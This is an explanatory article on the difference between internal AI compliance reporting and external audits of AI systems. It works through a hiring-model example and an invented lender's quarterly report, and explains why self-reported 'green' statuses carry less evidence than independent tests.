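# Internal AI compliance reports and the external audit of AI systems

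## What is the difference between reporting on an AI system and auditing it?

An internal AI compliance report is a periodic account that people inside an organisation write for its managers or board. It covers the AI systems the organisation builds or uses, their risks, and whether they meet the rules that apply to them. In an external audit, an outside body collects evidence, compares it with stated criteria (a law, a standard, the organisation's own policy) and signs a conclusion. A report and an audit may make the same claim about the same system, but they differ in who vouches for the claim and what work they did before signing it.

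Pressure for outside audits has grown during 2026. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals that call for independent assessors. But self-reporting remains common. In a follow-up review, the New York State comptroller found that New York City still relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools and has no complete inventory of them (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

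### One claim in four offices

An employer that uses a model to score job applications might announce that "our hiring model is monitored for bias". Readers of the announcement can't tell who does the monitoring, what they count as bias, how often they check for it, or what they do when they find it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, has a well-known model of the people who could fill those gaps. The IIA (2020) published the Three Lines Model as an update of the older "three lines of defense" and revised the paper in September 2024. A board sits at the top and answers to the organisation's stakeholders. Below it, people in the first line deliver the product or service, specialists in the second help them manage risk, and internal auditors in the third examine how well everyone else governs and manages risk. The lines are roles rather than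 departments, so one person can have both first- and second-line duties, and all three lines operate at the same time.

For the hiring model, the first line is the recruitment team and the analysts who keep the model running. They know which version is live, which applicants it scored and what changed in March. They can also measure bias, often with the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate in the screening divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 50 of 200 men pass (25%) and 40 of 200 women pass (20%), the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. The team can then replace "monitored for bias" with "we calculate impact ratios by sex every month, and June's was 0.8", which someone else could check. But the team chose the measure and the data, and it gets the extra work if the result is bad.

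The compliance office, in the second line, can judge the team's monitoring against a standard. Its officers can ask why the team looks at sex and not at race, or at the two combined, whether company policy allows a ratio of 0.8, and what anyone did in the month it fell to 0.7. The IIA assigns these specialists to support and challenge the first line. It also warns that they are "never fully independent from management", even where the chief compliance officer reports directly to the board, because their advice and testing feed into management's own decisions. For example, the officer who questions the bias monitoring may have approved the model's launch.

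Internal auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet them without management present. They can check that the monthly calculations were done, rerun a few, and trace a month's poor results to the decision that followed, if there was one. To stay independent, they may not make management's decisions or give assurance on anything their own department runs or recently ran. For example, an audit department that carried out the bias tests last year cannot give assurance on them this year.

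An outside auditor adds independence from the employer as a whole. Under New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, an employer may not screen candidates in the city with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) excludes as auditor anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, and anyone with a direct financial interest in either company. The audit can still be narrow, because the auditor only has to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

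That does check the first line's arithmetic, but the auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data and may, under some conditions, use data pooled from several employers. The law requires no particular action whatever the ratios are, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. An employer could therefore hold a valid bias audit and do no monitoring between annual calculations. The original claim was about monitoring, and internal auditors may be able to say more about that because they have more access, though they are less independent.

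### Lines and parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. Its numbering is separate from the three lines but easy to confuse with them. A first-party check comes from the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a hospital that examines a vendor's hiring tool before buying it. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

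All three of the IIA's lines are part of the first party, so internal audit, the third line, is a first-party check. This holds even when an outside consultant does the audit. ISO/IEC uses that case as its example of a first-party activity, because the consultant acts on the organisation's behalf and under its control.

Even the standards differ on who counts as a third party. ISO/IEC's vocabulary lists regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The AI literature uses the term more loosely still. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would seem to include the employer's own internal auditors. Customers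 therefore learn little from a company's claim of a "third-party assessment" unless they also know who controls the assessor.

### What an assurance engagement consists of

Assurance is a conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that someone other than the responsible party gives in order to raise a reader's confidence in a claim. Accountants have worked out most exactly what this takes. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements from the profession's international framework. Applied to the hiring model, they come out like this:

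- A three-party relationship. The responsible party (say, the head of recruitment) answers for the bias monitoring, a practitioner examines it, and intended users such as the board or a regulator rely on the result. At least one of those users has to be someone other than the responsible party.
- An appropriate subject matter, meaning something identifiable that people can measure consistently. "The monthly bias tests on version 4, January to June" would do. "Our commitment to fairness" would not.
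- Suitable criteria, which have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A policy that requires monthly impact ratios, and an investigation whenever one drops below 0.8, gives the practitioner something to judge against.
- Sufficient appropriate evidence, where "sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality. Six months of logs beat one screenshot on both counts.
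- A written report with the practitioner's conclusion, in wording that depends on how much work the practitioner did.

Of the elements on this list, a management report has a responsible party, readers and usually a subject. It may also have criteria, although the word "compliant" alone doesn't show which rule the author had in mind. It has no practitioner. The people responsible for the monitoring also measure it and report on it, and the board receives their conclusion without anyone having tested the evidence for it.

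That absence matters most when a report leaves something out. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, counts omissions as misstatements, whether or not they are intentional. If the half-yearly report gives the ratios for January to May but skips June, it can mislead even though every figure in it is correct, and nobody involved in writing it is responsible for checking for missing months.

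The practitioner need not come from outside the organisation. ICAEW's *The five elements* allows management and the board to count as two separate parties within one organisation, so an examination of management's work for the board's use can qualify. The person who reaches the conclusion must not be the person responsible for the work. An outside firm's involvement is not enough by itself. The international standard excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures", in which a firm carries out steps it agreed with the client beforehand. A consultant who helps the employer design its bias tests has given advice, even if the compliance report names the firm prominently.

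### Audit, evaluation, red teaming, certification, inspection

Writers on AI use "audit" for several activities that differ considerably in what they give the reader. The table describes each one for the hiring model.

| Activity | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measure what a system does or can do | Run 10,000 past applications through the model and compare pass rates |
| Red teaming | Try deliberately to make the system fail | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and look for different scores |
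| Audit | Compare evidence with requirements and reach a conclusion | Check whether the monthly bias tests took place, used the right data and led to action |
| Certification | Issue a third-party statement that a product or management system meets a standard | Certify the employer's system for managing AI risk |
| Inspection by a regulator | Check compliance with the law on behalf of a public authority | Ask the employer for its bias audit summary and its notices to candidates |

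*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that operate them. It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party who gives assurance about them. ISO/IEC adds that auditors fix the requirements before they begin. For example, a ratio of 0.78 is an evaluation result. An auditor needs that result to reach the audit finding that the ratio breached the company's floor of 0.8 and that nobody investigated.

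Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that red teaming has two aims, which call for different people. An organisation looking for unforeseen harms wants a broad group of testers with free rein, while one testing a particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. In either case, a red team that finds no problems has shown only that those testers found none in the time they had, and it has not checked whether the employer's monthly monitoring takes place.

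An audit is an examination, and a certification is a statement that commonly follows one. ISO/IEC calls an organisation's attestation of its own conformity a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party. It uses "inspection" for any examination of an object against requirements, whoever does it, while the everyday sense is narrower and involves a public authority. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a paper on these terms describes regulatory inspection as evaluation of a system against the regulations and norms of the place where it operates.

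New York City's AI hiring law has led to both inspections and an audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law and inspects employers by reviewing their compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement and called it "ineffective", citing faults including mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

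The AI literature often does not distinguish between these activities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on how much access auditors need, defines AI audits as "structured evaluations". New York City describes its bias audit as "an impartial evaluation", which is fair because the audit's mandatory core is a calculation.

Kim and colleagues make a different distinction, between audit and assurance. They describe an audit as a somewhat punitive examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also covers the process and involves working constructively with the people who build the system. They chose these terms to encourage a less adversarial practice. However, accountants treat the audit of a company's accounts as one kind of assurance, and an assessor who works continuously with the team to reduce risks comes close to the consulting that their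 standard excludes.

Outside testing may be meant to supplement a developer's own testing rather than to check its claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, lists "supplementation" among the functions of third-party assessors, meaning that they provide expertise the developer lacks or extra staff during busy periods of testing. This work is useful, but a developer that later cites it as independent confirmation of its safety claims is using it for a different purpose.

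### Who needs the report and who needs the audit

The manager who reads June's figures has to decide whether to retrain the model, switch it off or pay for another analyst. She needs the figures in July, and she needs to know what is still unresolved, such as a half-finished investigation, a supplier who hasn't replied or a test that somebody suspects is broken. An external audit that arrives the following spring is too late to help her. Brundage and colleagues, who write about developers of the most capable models, warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

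A customer, insurer or regulator must instead decide whether to rely on a company they cannot see inside. A more detailed internal report wouldn't help them much, because they are unsure whether to trust its author. Brundage and colleagues describe this as scepticism about companies "checking their own homework". They propose that auditors publish summarised or redacted findings for outsiders, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text. They present auditing as a complement to internal safety work and regulation, not a substitute for either. Audits also cost money, and they cost more when the auditor takes less on trust, so monthly audits are unlikely.

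The audit also depends on the report in a more practical way. Bogen notes that self-assessment leaves documents that can be examined later. If the recruitment team never recorded its monthly ratios, an outside auditor can calculate this year's from the surviving data, but cannot establish that anyone was checking them in February. Bogen also recommends that internal assessors and outside auditors share findings with each other, so that if the auditor finds a month missing, the compliance office changes what it asks the team for the next month.

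## What should a periodic AI risk and compliance report for management contain?

Suppose that a lender's compliance office sends management a short report on AI each quarter. The lender is invented, and so are its figures. The report for the second quarter reads, in full:

> AI systems in use: 40. Compliant: 36 (90%). Not compliant, fixes under way: 4.

A manager can't do much with a report that says only that four of a lender's 40 AI systems fail to comply. She doesn't know which four they are or what rule they break, whether anyone has tested the other 36, or whether the lender has only 40 systems.

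### Where the contents come from

No single standard has a complete template for a better report, but three bodies of rules supply most of the parts.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the management system at planned intervals. ISO's management-system standards share much of their text, so the inputs to this review largely match those in the information-security standard, ISO 27001. The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 9.3.2* paraphrases them: the status of actions from earlier reviews, changes inside and outside the organisation, changes in what interested parties need, trends in failures and corrective actions, monitoring results, audit results, and chances to improve. The list also includes feedback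 from interested parties and progress in treating risks, which may be particular to information security, though a lender would want both anyway. The review must produce decisions about improvements and changes to the system, and according to Cyberday's *9.3.3*, the organisation must keep a record of them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. *Govern*, NIST's guidance for the part of the framework on policies and responsibilities, covers legal requirements, risk scales, periodic review, incident response and an inventory of AI systems.

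Bank supervisors have the most detailed rules, because banks used statistical models to make decisions long before the current wave of AI. They call the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model "model risk". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) comes closest to listing what a report should contain. In its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the PRA expects boards to receive regular reports that compare the firm's model risk with its "risk appetite", the level and types of risk the board has agreed to accept. The reports should describe how well the controls work, the significant risks from individual models and from all of them together, significant changes in performance, and how far the firm complies with its own framework. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) amended one paragraph on another matter and did not change these expectations.

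Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is more specific about the records on which such a report is based. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly covers AI, lists the facts that an institution should keep on record about each model.

The US has moved towards fewer instructions. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that many companies outside banking had also borrowed from. The new guidance is not binding, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It would cover a credit-scoring model but not a customer chatbot built on a language model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and announced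 an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

These rules suit organisations that run many ordinary AI systems. Frontier developers write risk reports for a different purpose, which is to argue how dangerous their own models are.

### Systems, tiers, owners and suppliers

The report should begin with the inventory of AI systems, because every percentage in the report depends on the total number of systems. NIST suggests that a good inventory should make it quick to find out, for example, how many models are live and how many users they affect, and warns that a partial inventory may not be as valuable as a full one. The report should therefore state the number of systems and how and when people searched for them. OSFI expects institutions to survey the whole organisation periodically for new models, including vendors' models.

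Gaps in AI inventories seem to be common. UK Finance, the banking trade body, points to models inside purchased products, such as software for fraud prevention or customer segmentation. Only 5 of 20 US federal agencies had complete and accurate AI inventories in 2024, according to ClearPoint Strategy, a software vendor that attributes the count to the Government Accountability Office. A manager who knows about such gaps can decide whether to pay for another search before relying on the rest of the report.

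Each system also needs a risk tier, which determines what the lender tests first and how thoroughly. The PRA bases the tier on materiality (how much money or how many customers a model affects, and how important its decisions are) and on complexity. OSFI wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, the risk before any controls. It considers it useful for senior management to see the residual risk, the risk left after controls, but doesn't expect that to drive oversight. If residual risk set the tier, the credit team could move its scoring model into a low tier by pointing to its own controls, and so avoid the tests that might show those controls don't work. The PRA also wants a model's validators to reassess its tier independently.

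For any high-tier system, the report should show both impact and likelihood, because a single risk score can hide how severe a risk is. NIST describes the common method of multiplying impact by likelihood. If both are rated from 1 to 5, a rare disaster (5 × 1) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5).

The owner should be a named person, mainly so that a manager with a question about a system knows whom to call. Under the PRA's rules, the owner is responsible for monitoring the model, putting it in the right tier and keeping its inventory entry accurate. ClearPoint Strategy reports that 21.5% of initiatives with a named owner on its platform reach completion, against 8.7% of those without one. This is weak evidence that naming an owner helps, because well-organised teams are probably more likely both to name owners and to finish their initiatives.

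The same list should include systems from suppliers. The PRA holds boards responsible for these too, and expects a firm to check that the supplier's validation meets the firm's own standards and to validate its own use of the product. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods, but still recommends comparing the product's outputs with actual outcomes. For its fraud-detection tool, the lender should therefore report the supplier's claims separately from the results on its own customers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate belongs with the supplier's claims, because it covers the supplier's management system, not how many legitimate customers the tool blocks. Management can then decide whether to renew the contract, negotiate for more information or restrict the tool's use.

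### Obligations, test results and changes

Several rules can apply to one system. The lender's credit-scoring model has to satisfy discrimination law, data-protection law, any duty to tell applicants why they were rejected, and the lender's own policy, and it can meet three of these but fail the fourth. The PRA expects firms to assess their compliance with both internal policies and regulation, and to report on it to the board.

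The report should mark each obligation as met, not met, not applicable or not tested, at least for high-tier systems. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", people will tend to tick "yes" for a system that nobody has tested. A status for each obligation also lets management send a problem to the right people, who might be lawyers, engineers or whoever writes the rejection letters. It also helps to report compliance separately from risk, because a system's risk level doesn't show whether it complies, and even a low-risk system can break several rules. NIST mentions red, amber and green as one possible scale for risk, and if the lender used the same colours for compliance, its managers would soon confuse the two.

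Test results should come with the threshold and the earlier results. Suppose the lender's policy allows a gap of 1.0 percentage point between the default rate the scoring model predicts and the actual rate. The gap was 0.4 points in last year's fourth quarter, 0.6 in the first quarter of this year and 0.9 in the second. A colour-coded report would have shown green in all three quarters. With the numbers, a manager can see that a breach next quarter is likely and order a recalibration now. The PRA likewise wants the board's risk appetite to include performance thresholds and tolerance for errors, and it wants boards to hear about significant changes over time.

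Management also needs a list of material changes to decide which tests to repeat and whether to limit a system until they are done. OSFI lists changes to algorithms or parameters, breaches of performance limits and significant changes in data among the events that should lead to a new review. A change of use matters just as much. The lender might build a model to rank existing customers for higher credit limits, and a year later find that a branch uses it to reject new applicants. The evidence for the model would no longer apply, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The PRA's inventory would help because it compares a model's intended use with its actual use.

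### Incidents, exceptions and overdue work

In May the lender's chatbot wrongly told 14 customers that they could skip a payment free of charge, which is an incident. In June the arrears system queued 300 default letters to customers who were keeping to an agreed payment plan, but a clerk happened to notice and stopped the batch. A report limited to actual harm would leave out the letters because no customer suffered. Near misses like this are worth reporting because management can fix the control before the next batch.

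Each entry should state what happened, how many people it affected, how long it lasted and how the lender found out. If customers keep finding errors before the lender does, the lender's monitoring is poor. A report of "no incidents" means little if nobody monitors the system.

Exceptions are cases where management knowingly lets a system run outside the rules. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before its validation is complete, perhaps with limits on its use or closer monitoring. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if there are compensating measures or a justification. The report should name the person who accepted the risk and give the reason, the compensating measure and the end date, since an exception without an end date is in effect a change of policy. It should also give the total number of exceptions, because exceptions that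 were each reasonable may together exceed what the board agreed to. The PRA lists exceptions among the things a firm's risk appetite should measure.

For each overdue action, the report should list the original deadline, the current deadline, and the number of times the deadline has moved. Otherwise, a team that sets a new deadline every quarter would never appear late. The manager usually has to choose between adding people and switching the system off until the fix is ready.

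The report should then list what the lender doesn't know. A good inventory already records some of these gaps, such as the risks that a model leaves out or the limits of its data. Others concern the report itself, such as a subsidiary that nobody has searched or a supplier that hasn't answered a letter. Management needs to see the gaps to decide which to pay to close and which to tolerate.

Lastly, the report should state the decisions that the compliance office wants from management. A review under ISO/IEC 42001 has to end in recorded decisions, so it makes sense to present them as choices, with the cost of each and the consequence of doing nothing. A request to "note the position" gives management nothing to decide.

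### Why each status needs a date, a source and a tester

A compliance status applies to one version of a system at one time. The entry "fair-lending policy: compliant" omits both the version and the date. If the entry instead reads "fair-lending policy: met; validation team, test of version 6 on 12,000 past applications, 10 February", a reader can check whether version 6 is still running. In this example, version 7 replaced it on 14 April and added a new source of data on applicants.

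The source shows what kind of evidence supports a claim, such as a test log, a supplier's letter or a remark in a meeting. The tester's name shows whether that person had a stake in the result. The PRA says validators should have no part in developing a model and no stake in its approval. An owner's statement may well be true, but the report should identify it as the owner's.

Dates also allow a simple automatic check. OSFI's list of inventory fields includes the model's version, deployment date, reviewer, and most recent and next review dates. If the lender records a deployment date for every version, a spreadsheet can compare it with the date of the last review and change the status to "not tested since last change" when the review is older. Someone still has to decide which changes count, because correcting a spelling mistake on a screen shouldn't require a retest. The PRA expects firms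 to have criteria for this in their policies, which is better than leaving the decision to an owner who has a reason to avoid a retest.

### The lender's 90%, recounted

When the compliance office adds dates, sources and testers to its list, it finds that the evidence for the 36 "compliant" systems varies widely. People outside the owning team tested 20 of them within the past year, on versions that are still in use. For 10, the only evidence is the owner's statement that the system complies. The other 6, including the credit-scoring model, passed an independent test before their last major change. The owners of the 4 noncompliant systems reported the failures themselves, and nobody else has tested those systems this year. So 20 of the 40 systems (50%) have current independent testing.

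In July the office searches supplier invoices and surveys staff, and finds 10 systems that were not on the list. The figure falls to 20 of 50, or 40%.

This 40% is the lowest possible compliance rate, because it counts none of the 26 systems whose status is now unknown (10 + 6 + 10) as compliant. If all 26 comply, the rate is 92% (46 of 50), slightly better than the original claim. Both figures assume that the 20 tests were right and that the 4 known failures remain. The office's 90% could turn out to be nearly correct, but the office didn't have the evidence to claim it.

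Even 50 may be too low a count. Suppose the July search found 30 systems, 20 of which were already on the list, so the list contained two thirds of what the search found. If the 40 listed systems are also two thirds of all systems, the true total is 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60, and about 10 are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the search was no more likely to find listed systems than unlisted ones, which is doubtful here. The list and the search will probably both miss a free tool that one analyst uses in a browser, so 60 is more likely to be too low than too high.

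Here is the same report, rewritten:

> **AI systems, second quarter: position at 31 July**
>
> We know of 50 AI systems. For 20 of them (40%), people outside the owning team tested the current version within the past year and found that it complied. Four don't comply. We don't know whether the other 26 comply.

| Evidence | Systems | Of these, high tier | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a current independent test | 20 | 5 | Retest on schedule |
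| Passed an independent test before the last major change | 6 | 3 | Retest high tier by 31 August |
| Owner's word only | 10 | 2 | Test high tier by 30 September |
| Known not to comply | 4 | 1 | Fixes under way, one overdue |
| Found in July, not yet assessed | 10 | 2 (provisional) | Assess by 31 August |

> **Credit scoring** is a high-tier system owned by the head of personal lending. Version 7 has had no independent test. By the owner's figures, the gap between predicted and actual defaults has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the limit is 1.0. We had one **incident**, in which the chatbot gave wrong advice to 14 customers, and we learned of it from a customer. We also had one **near miss**, in which 300 default letters were stopped by chance. There is one **exception**: the loan-pricing model is in use before its validation is complete, which the chief risk officer has accepted until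 31 August for loans under £10,000 only. The fix to one system's rejection letters is **overdue**. It was first due on 31 March, and the deadline has moved twice. **Suppliers** provide 18 of the 50 systems, and the fraud tool's supplier hasn't told us when it last changed its model. We **don't know** the full number of systems because our search left out the car-finance subsidiary, and we may have 60 or more. **Management needs to decide** whether to (1) spend £40,000 on an independent test of credit scoring by 31 August, or send all loans above £5,000 to a human underwriter until we can test it; (2) suspend the two high-tier systems found in July, or name a person who accepts the risk until we have assessed them; and (3) extend the search to car finance.

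The new version makes the lender look worse, although the only change is that the search found 10 unlisted systems. Managers who reward a high percentage should expect this, because a compliance office that looks for unlisted systems will lower its own score. In the first year or two, a falling figure may reflect better work.

### How often, and what can't wait

The standards largely let the organisation choose how often to report. startiso's *Module 5*, an unofficial course on ISO/IEC 42001, describes quarterly or annual management reviews as typical. The PRA asks for "regular" reports to the board and a self-assessment against its principles at least once a year. It also expects the audit committee to receive a report on models used for financial reporting at least once a year, early enough for the external auditor to use it in planning. The Federal Reserve expects the frequency of monitoring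 reports to depend on the nature and importance of the model and on the arrival of new data.

A reasonable schedule for the lender might be monthly figures on high-tier systems, a full report to management each quarter and a board version each quarter or half-year. Reporting more often than the evidence changes is wasteful. For example, if borrowers' defaults only become visible after several months, a weekly default figure will mostly be noise.

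Some events shouldn't wait for the next report. OSFI expects institutions to define thresholds for breaches and procedures for escalation, and to share issues promptly with the people concerned. The lender might require a call to the chief risk officer on the same day when:

- a high-tier system crosses a performance limit, or someone finds it in use for a purpose that nobody approved;
- a system has harmed customers or has probably broken the law;
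- an exception has expired and the system is still running;
- a search finds an unlisted system that makes decisions about customers;
- a supplier has changed a high-tier model without notice.

It is better to write this list before anything goes wrong, because an owner has reasons to wait for more data during an incident, and waiting can use up the time a law allows for notifying a regulator. The owner also shouldn't be the only person who can escalate a problem. The PRA wants validators to have the standing and incentives to report a model's limitations and escalate serious problems promptly.

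### The management version and the board version

Managers run the systems, so they need the full list with owners, deadlines and test results. They decide who fixes the rejection letters and in which order to do the retests. Directors decide how much risk the lender should take, whether management has the money and staff to stay within that limit, and whether to stop a line of business that can't do so. The PRA's four topics for board reports fit these decisions because they mostly cover the whole set of models and the trend. Directors also need some detail on the few most important systems, because the PRA expects them to challenge the outputs of the most material models and to understand those models' limitations, what happens if they perform badly, and what protections are in place.

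The lender's board would probably receive the opening paragraph, the table, the entry on credit scoring, the total number of exceptions compared with the agreed limit, and any decision too large for management to make. The report to the board could include the 300 letters if they are the third near miss of the same type. Otherwise, they would go only to management.

The board's version of the report is shorter than management's and may also make the results look better than they are. For example, the owner writes "not retested since April", the department head changes this to "retest scheduled", and the board sees a green status marker. OSFI asks for transparent and consistent reporting at the different levels of an institution. In practice, both versions should use the same data from the same date, with the same denominator, and the board's version should keep the "not tested" category.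 Directors should also be able to request the management version at any time.

### Would anyone read it?

The most serious practical objection to a report with so many elements is that managers already receive more reports than they can read. If each of the lender's 50 systems had eight obligations, a complete report would contain 400 statuses, each with a date, a source and a tester. People read the original three figures, but few would finish a report this long.

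The objection is right about the 400 statuses. An author can even use a long report to hide things, because putting the credit-scoring problem on page 47 discloses it with little risk that anyone will act. But the rewritten report is about a page long and leaves the detail in the inventory, where a manager can look up any row that worries her. Most of the improvement came from splitting one number into five, which adds perhaps a minute of reading.

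A reader who stops at the first page depends on the author's selection, and the author works for the people whose work the report covers. The board can reduce this dependence by deciding some of that page's contents in advance. It might require the page always to include the total number of systems, the number without current independent testing, every high-tier breach and every expired exception, even if the author considers them unimportant.

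The records also take staff time, and small organisations can do with less. The PRA accepts that a firm with few or simple models can have a lighter inventory and simpler tiers. A company with five AI tools could put everything in a five-row table. At a larger company, the compliance office can remove a column from the report if nobody has used it to make a decision for a year. It should keep that column in the inventory, because an auditor may need dates and test records that managers never looked at.

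## How much does a self-reported status tell the reader?

A self-reported status is a statement such as "compliant" or "green" that comes from the people responsible for a system and has not been independently checked. For ten of the lender's 40 systems, the only evidence of compliance was the owners' own statement. A manager's trust in those statements should depend mostly on how often the owners would also report green for a system that fails, which they can do without lying.

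### How an honest report misleads

A report can cover only the systems its authors know about. In 2025 the New York State comptroller found that the state's technology office had no inventory of the AI systems in use, more than a year after it issued an AI policy, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). New York City does collect a list from its agencies. When the comptroller criticised the city's reliance on self-reporting in 2026, a spokesman replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, as City & State (2026) reported. The number could have risen because agencies are reporting more completely or just because they are using more AI.

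The test behind a status may also be narrower than the status suggests. Suppose the lender checks its chatbot's answers only in English and marks "accuracy: met", but a tenth of its customers write in Polish. The owner reported the test correctly, but nobody has tested the answers those customers get.

Test results go out of date even when the software stays the same, because customers, laws and the ways staff use a system change. If 3% of compliant systems stopped complying each month and nobody fixed them, about 69% would still comply a year after passing their test (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69).

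People tend to soften the wording of bad news as they pass it up an organization. For example, "not retested since April" becomes "retest scheduled" and then a green marker. If three people in a row each pass on a warning intact 80% of the time, it reaches the board intact about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

A self-reported status also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. A lender sees which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its scoring model could turn away reliable people for years without a recorded error, and the model's owner would honestly report a green status.

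### Incentives to overstate

Owners also have reasons to prefer a green status, since a bad result means extra work for their own team. They can avoid reporting bad news without writing anything false. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, draws on older research in economics and environmental policy to describe two ways of doing so. Firms may choose not to measure something because the measurement could be used against them, or they may measure it and publish the result only when publishing costs them less than silence. By the study's estimate, an employer that ignores the hiring law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines (365 days at $1,500), but a published audit that reveals discrimination could expose it to a much more expensive lawsuit.

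Workload can have a similar effect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains them partly on simulated tasks called environments, and automated monitors flag environments that seem flawed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Every flag needed a human decision, and dismissing it was presumably the quickest option.

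### What a green status is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much these problems matter. In an example where all the inputs are invented, 800 of 1,000 AI systems actually comply. Owners report green for 98% of the compliant systems and 70% of the noncompliant ones. An independent test passes 95% of the compliant systems and 15% of the noncompliant ones.

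| Result | Comply | Don't comply | Share that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reports green | 784 | 140 | 85% |
| Owner doesn't report green | 16 | 60 | 21% |
| Passes independent test | 760 | 30 | 96% |
| Fails independent test | 40 | 170 | 19% |

Before seeing any report, a reader should be 80% confident that a given system complies. A green status raises that confidence to only about 85% (784 of 924), while a pass on the independent test raises it to about 96% (760 of 790).

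The odds of compliance start at 4 to 1, or 80%. A green status multiplies these odds by 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, which gives 5.6 to 1, or 85%. A pass multiplies the starting odds by 0.95 / 0.15 ≈ 6.3, which gives about 25 to 1, or 96%.

The value of a green status depends most on the share of noncompliant systems that get one anyway, which is 70%. If owners cut that share to 15%, a reader could be 96% confident that a system with a green status is compliant, the same as with the independent test. If owners instead reported green for every compliant system, up from 98%, the reader's confidence would rise only from 84.8% to 85.1%. The independent test is worse than the owners at recognising compliant systems but far better at catching noncompliant ones.

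The reader's conclusion also depends on what share of systems they believed complied before seeing the report. If they believed only half did, a green status would raise their estimate that this system complies to 58%, and a pass would raise it to 86%. But the green status multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.4 whatever share they started with.

When an owner declines to report green, the chance that the system is noncompliant rises from 20% to 79%, almost as high as after a failed independent test (81%). Owners rarely admit to problems that don't exist, so a manager can usually act on an admission without paying for a test first.

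A system that is reported green and also passes the test has about a 97% chance of complying, if the owner and the tester make unrelated mistakes. If the tester works from the owner's log, and the log omits the Polish conversations, both will make the same mistake and the test result will add less evidence.

In practice, nobody knows the 70% figure in advance. An organisation can estimate it by having someone independent test a random sample of systems, including green ones. Testing may also lower the figure, since owners who expect a retest have a reason to be careful.

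### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried something like this experiment. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires the yearly bias audit described earlier. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites. They must tell candidates that a tool will assess them and which qualifications and characteristics it considers. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but according to Wright and colleagues, employers must offer one only if another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

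The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets this definition. Two companies using identical software could correctly reach opposite answers.

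About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for the documents of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues found no posted audit for about 95% of the employers, but they don't conclude that these employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have put the report on an obscure page, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private to limit its legal risk. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that show they comply but can't tell how many of the others are violating the law.

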